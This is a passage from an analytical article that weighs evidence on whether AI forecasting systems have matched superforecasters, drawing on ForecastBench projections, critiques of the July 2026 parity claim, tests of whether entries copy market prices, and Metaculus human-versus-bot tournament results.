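| October 2025 | Brier score | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| January 2026 | Brier score | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| March 2026 | Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
| March 2026 | Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

The two March dates differ only because the metric changed. An improvement in Brier score from 0.12 to 0.10 raises the index by 3.0 points, from 65.4 to 68.4. A further improvement to 0.08 raises it by 3.3 points, to 71.7. Extending a straight line through the first two index values adds only another 3.0 points, so it gives a later date. Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence that progress was closer to a straight line in one metric than in the other. They did not explain the larger delay, from November 2026 to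 March 2027, which happened before the metric changed.

In July 2026, FRI reported likely parity, four months before the earliest projected date in the table and ten months before the latest. That month is inside all four intervals, but they are so wide that this is a weak test. The projections estimated when the best models' trend would reach the superforecasters' score. That is a stricter standard than FRI's July finding, which was that the remaining difference was too small to detect.

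FRI's January projections for the two question types came closer. It expected AI systems to reach parity on dataset questions in June 2026 and on market questions in August. They did so in May and at the end of June, respectively. The overall date was later than both, probably because an entry has to do well on both types, and different models had led on each.

People mostly predicted later dates. Bastani and colleagues cite a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In February 2026, FRI published a survey of its expert panel on when AI would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

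The July result makes the later dates look too late but doesn't rule them out, because the panel was asked when AI would beat superforecasters, not when it would match them. One superforecaster on the panel expected the last part of the improvement to be "brutally hard". Others expected AI to win early, but partly because of the benchmark's design.

### Waiting for new human forecasts

Dominus's analysis contains the latest detailed standings, from 10 and 11 August 2026. On market questions, Cassi had an index score of 76.6, compared with 75.6 for superforecasters. Cassi's Brier score was 0.0220 better than the market's (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 better (0.0016 to 0.0354). These intervals overlap almost completely, so the order could easily change as more questions resolve.

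FRI had promised both the new superforecaster round and quantile questions for autumn 2026. Forecasters answer quantile questions with a value instead of a probability, such as the weekly change in Apple's share price that has a 95% chance of not being exceeded. Neither seems to have appeared by early December. Alexander, who had spoken to FRI staff, still relied on the July result when he wrote on 19 November that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

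In *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, Good Judgment called for a continuing competition in which people and AI systems can update their forecasts, rather than just a repeat of the 2024 study.

Metaculus has newer results from direct competition between people and AI systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals ranked above every AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20.03 points, which was statistically significant. These results also suggest that AI systems have nearly closed the gap, although the professionals are not FRI's superforecasters.

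## Does the 2026 result show that AI forecasts as well as superforecasters?

Good Judgment has made most of the published objections to FRI's July finding. It sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead of AI. But FRI raised some of the same objections, and readers can check others against published data.

### A human score from 2024

AI systems keep improving, but FRI still compares them with forecasts that people made in July 2024. In its July reply, Good Judgment said those people worked largely alone, with little updating. In its April commentary, it had made the stronger claim that they did not work in teams.

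The April claim is wrong as stated, because the study by Karger and colleagues included a group stage with discussion. Good Judgment's objection to the size of the groups is stronger. The study had an average of eight superforecasters per question, while Good Judgment typically assigns at least 16 to each question, even for a basic client job, and adds red teams to look for flaws in the forecasts.

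More forecasters alone would probably not have changed the human score much. Suppose each person's error has one part that everyone shares and one part that is individual. Averaging eight people's forecasts cuts the variance of the individual part to an eighth, and averaging 16 cuts it to a sixteenth, so doubling the group removes only another 6% of one person's individual variance and none of the shared error. (FRI used medians, which behave similarly.) Discussion could help more, because it can correct shared mistakes. Good Judgment cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project, an earlier research programme, in which teams consistently beat individuals.

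The lack of updating is a weaker objection, because neither superforecasters nor AI systems can change their ForecastBench forecasts after the due date. The July finding is therefore about forecasts made on a single day. Good Judgment's clients get forecasts that change with the news, and FRI has not tested whether AI is as good as superforecasters at updating.

Superforecasters may also have improved since 2024. De Neufville writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. De Neufville is a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. If superforecasters do better in a new round, some of the improvement could come from AI, so FRI will need to know which tools they used.

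A reader of Bastani and colleagues' October 2025 post made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single LLM with the median of a crowd is unfair to AI. This was a fair point about GPT-4.5, but it applies less to the leading systems of July 2026, because Cassi combines several models and xAI averages eight forecasts. But combining models doesn't guarantee a good score. None of the combinations that Karger and colleagues tried in 2024 reached their top ten.

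AI teams also get many attempts, since they can enter a new system every two weeks, while the superforecasters had one round. Good Judgment quotes a superforecaster on FRI's expert panel who warned that with enough evaluations an AI system would eventually pass "by chance". The best of several hundred entries has probably been lucky as well as good, so its score likely overstates its accuracy. Something similar happened in spring 2026, when four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March, but three had fallen below them by mid-April. Luck is a less likely explanation for the July result on dataset questions, where 17 entries were ahead. On market questions, only Cassi and one anonymous entry were ahead, so luck could matter more there.

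### Could AI systems be repeating the market price?

A forecaster who copies an accurate market price gets a good score without doing any forecasting. FRI found this in its own results in 2025. According to Bastani and colleagues, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. The forecasts matched the market price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point. As a result, GPT-4.5 ranked first among the models on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

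Bastani and colleagues also found that models given no prices improved on market questions by 0.036 Brier points a year, compared with 0.015 on the leaderboard where models receive prices. The models' own forecasting was therefore improving, and copying prices had hidden some of that progress.

FRI did not discuss copying in its July 2026 announcement, and Good Judgment complained that nobody had examined whether the leading systems do it. Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, addressed the question in August.

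Dominus compared the market with all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions, using bootstrapping to test whether each entry's Brier score was reliably better or worse than the market's. Two entries looked reliably better, Cassi's newer entry and the superforecaster median, but Dominus estimated that luck alone would produce about two such results in so many tests. After a standard correction for multiple tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better.

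Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the test compared them with the price on the due date, which is more accurate. So an entry that copied the supplied price could still count as worse than the market. The 442 may also include FRI's own test runs in which models received no price.

Without the correction, the p-values are 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus argues that these are fair to use because FRI and Good Judgment had already singled out both in July. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, whom FRI chose as its yardstick before any of the questions resolved. But FRI singled out Cassi because it had just passed the superforecasters on market questions, and Dominus's test included some of the same results, so Cassi's p-value overstates the evidence.

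Dominus also calculated the score that a forecaster would get by repeating the supplied price on every market question. The due-date price had an average Brier score of 0.0769, and the supplied price was worse by about 0.0076:

(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100 = 70.9

The table compares this with other scores on market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
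| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Copying the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Copying the supplied price | 70.9 |
| FRI's own models with the supplied price (median) | 68.1 |
| FRI's own models without a price (median) | 51.5 |

Copying the price scores 70.9, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, about three quarters, scored no higher than that. Always forecasting 50% scores 50, as the last row shows.

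Cassi scored 4.3 points more than it would have by copying the newest price, so copying alone can't explain its result. It may still start from the price and adjust it, but the superforecasters also saw prices and could do the same. One described moving their forecast towards that of a more confident crowd. Both scores therefore reflect what the forecasters added to the market's information.

Some other entries stay very close to the market price. An anonymous entry called red-lizard was within half a percentage point of it on 67% of its forecasts, and another, blue-turtle, on 58%. This doesn't prove that they copied the price, because many market questions are nearly settled and any sensible forecast on those will be close to it. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so Dominus could not tell whether they used the supplied price, found a newer one or reached a similar number independently.

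Dominus's index figures agree with FRI's. For example, subtracting Cassi's margin from the market's average gives 0.0549 (0.0769 − 0.0220), which converts to the 76.6 on FRI's leaderboard. The match confirms the scores but not the significance tests, which Dominus ran on FRI's public files.

### Do the questions suit machines?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and Good Judgment agree that dataset questions favour AI. A good way to answer these questions is to look up a data series and work out how often similar changes have happened before. FRI considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events.

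Good Judgment replied that some market questions are really dataset questions. FRI's examples of market questions included whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment is right about these two, but it doesn't estimate how common such questions are. FRI could test this objection by comparing Cassi and the superforecasters only on market questions with no obvious data series. The sample would be very small, because the superforecasters forecast just 57 market questions that have resolved.

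De Neufville doubts that judgement matters as much as this objection assumes, and no longer thinks, as in 2025, that LLMs can't compete with the best people on social and political questions. People often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and AI has time to do the analysis. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Neither question had a convenient data series. De Neufville works with Preseen, which is a reason for some caution, and two examples don't show how often such research improves a forecast.

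Good Judgment also objects that AI teams can prepare for the dataset templates, which were new to the superforecasters in July 2024. This could explain part of AI's lead on dataset questions but not Cassi's lead on market questions, which don't use templates.

The yes/no format is a more basic limit, because most of Good Judgment's client work requires probabilities for several outcomes or for a range of values. For example, a forecaster may be right that inflation will probably exceed 3% but misjudge the chance that it exceeds 6%, which could matter more to a bank.

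ForecastBench also no longer tests conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens. Alexander's example is the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. FRI staff told Alexander that AI did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested this about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts. FRI was preparing a new test.

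The combination questions that FRI dropped in 2025 had provided the numbers needed for a conditional forecast:

P(B if A) = P(A and B) / [P(A and B) + P(A and not B)]

If a model gives a 6% chance of both a Democratic win and a crash, and a 44% chance of a Democratic win without a crash, its forecasts imply a 12% chance (6/50) of a crash if the Democrats win. The current leaderboard cannot show whether models have improved at such questions since 2024.

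Even an accurate conditional forecast doesn't show a policy-maker what a choice would cause. For example, a weak economy could both help the Democrats win and lead to a crash, without their victory contributing to the crash.

Someone also has to choose the questions. In Good Judgment's trials, AI wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data, had ambiguous rules for deciding the answer, or missed the political context. The company gives no error rates, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem is.

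On some subjects, matching superforecasters is not a high standard. Alexander notes that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a group of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year, but it had solved one by November.

### What happens in direct competition?

Metaculus gives people and AI systems the same questions at the same time, so it doesn't need to adjust for difficulty. It also hides the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems, which it calls bots. In its main comparison, it combines the forecasts of ten professionals and compares them with the combined forecasts of the ten best bots. On a yes/no question, the bots' score is:

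100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it)

A negative score means the professionals did better. If they gave the actual outcome a 70% probability and the bots gave it 57%, the bots would score about −20.

Wilson gives the bots' average score in six tournaments.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Significant win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
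| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

Good Judgment wrote in July that professionals had won all of Metaculus's quarterly competitions by a large margin, but neither 2026 result fits that description. Metaculus gives a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for spring, which rules out an AI deficit even a quarter as large as the one in the second quarter of 2025. The summer gap was smaller, but its p-value of 0.935 implies a wider interval, roughly six points on either side, so it is not stronger evidence of equality than the spring result.

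In the spring tournament, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots scored −2.51 on yes/no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and 3.47 on numerical questions, where forecasters give a range of values. A year earlier, they had scored −23.2 on numerical questions. The spring comparison included only 21 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions, so it is weak evidence that bots can handle formats that ForecastBench leaves out.

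Metaculus also ranks people and bots individually, which is close to what the reader of FRI's October post wanted. Professionals do better in this ranking, with nine of the ten placing above every bot in spring and four doing so in summer. A bot named cassi ranked below all ten in spring, but its score was close to the lowest professional's, and the tournament began months before Cassi's May entry on ForecastBench.

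Combining bots seems to improve their forecasts, as long as the bots are good. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. But in summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, with cassi in fourth. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time.

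De Neufville compares these contests to exhibition matches, and a bot can rank high partly because it answers many questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the example of a Metaculus bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone ahead of it was in that group, and it had beaten fewer than half of them.

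The Financial Times compared AI with superforecasters on a narrower subject, the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper ran an AI system on past decisions, with controls to stop it from using later knowledge. The AI was about as accurate as the market. According to its written reasoning for the April 2026 meeting, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers, and the newspaper concluded that the AI could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

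Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. It gives the example of September 2025, when they stayed at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at first below 90%. The cut happened, but a single decision like this shows little. A forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, only slightly worse than the superforecasters' score of 0.

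An earlier Financial Times analysis is better evidence for the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* summarises it as finding that they were 30% more accurate on average than futures markets on Federal Reserve decisions in 2024–2025. The sample is small, because the Federal Reserve normally sets rates only eight times a year. But these superforecasters were doing their usual work for Good Judgment, which includes discussing and updating their forecasts. FRI has not yet compared AI with superforecasters who work this way.
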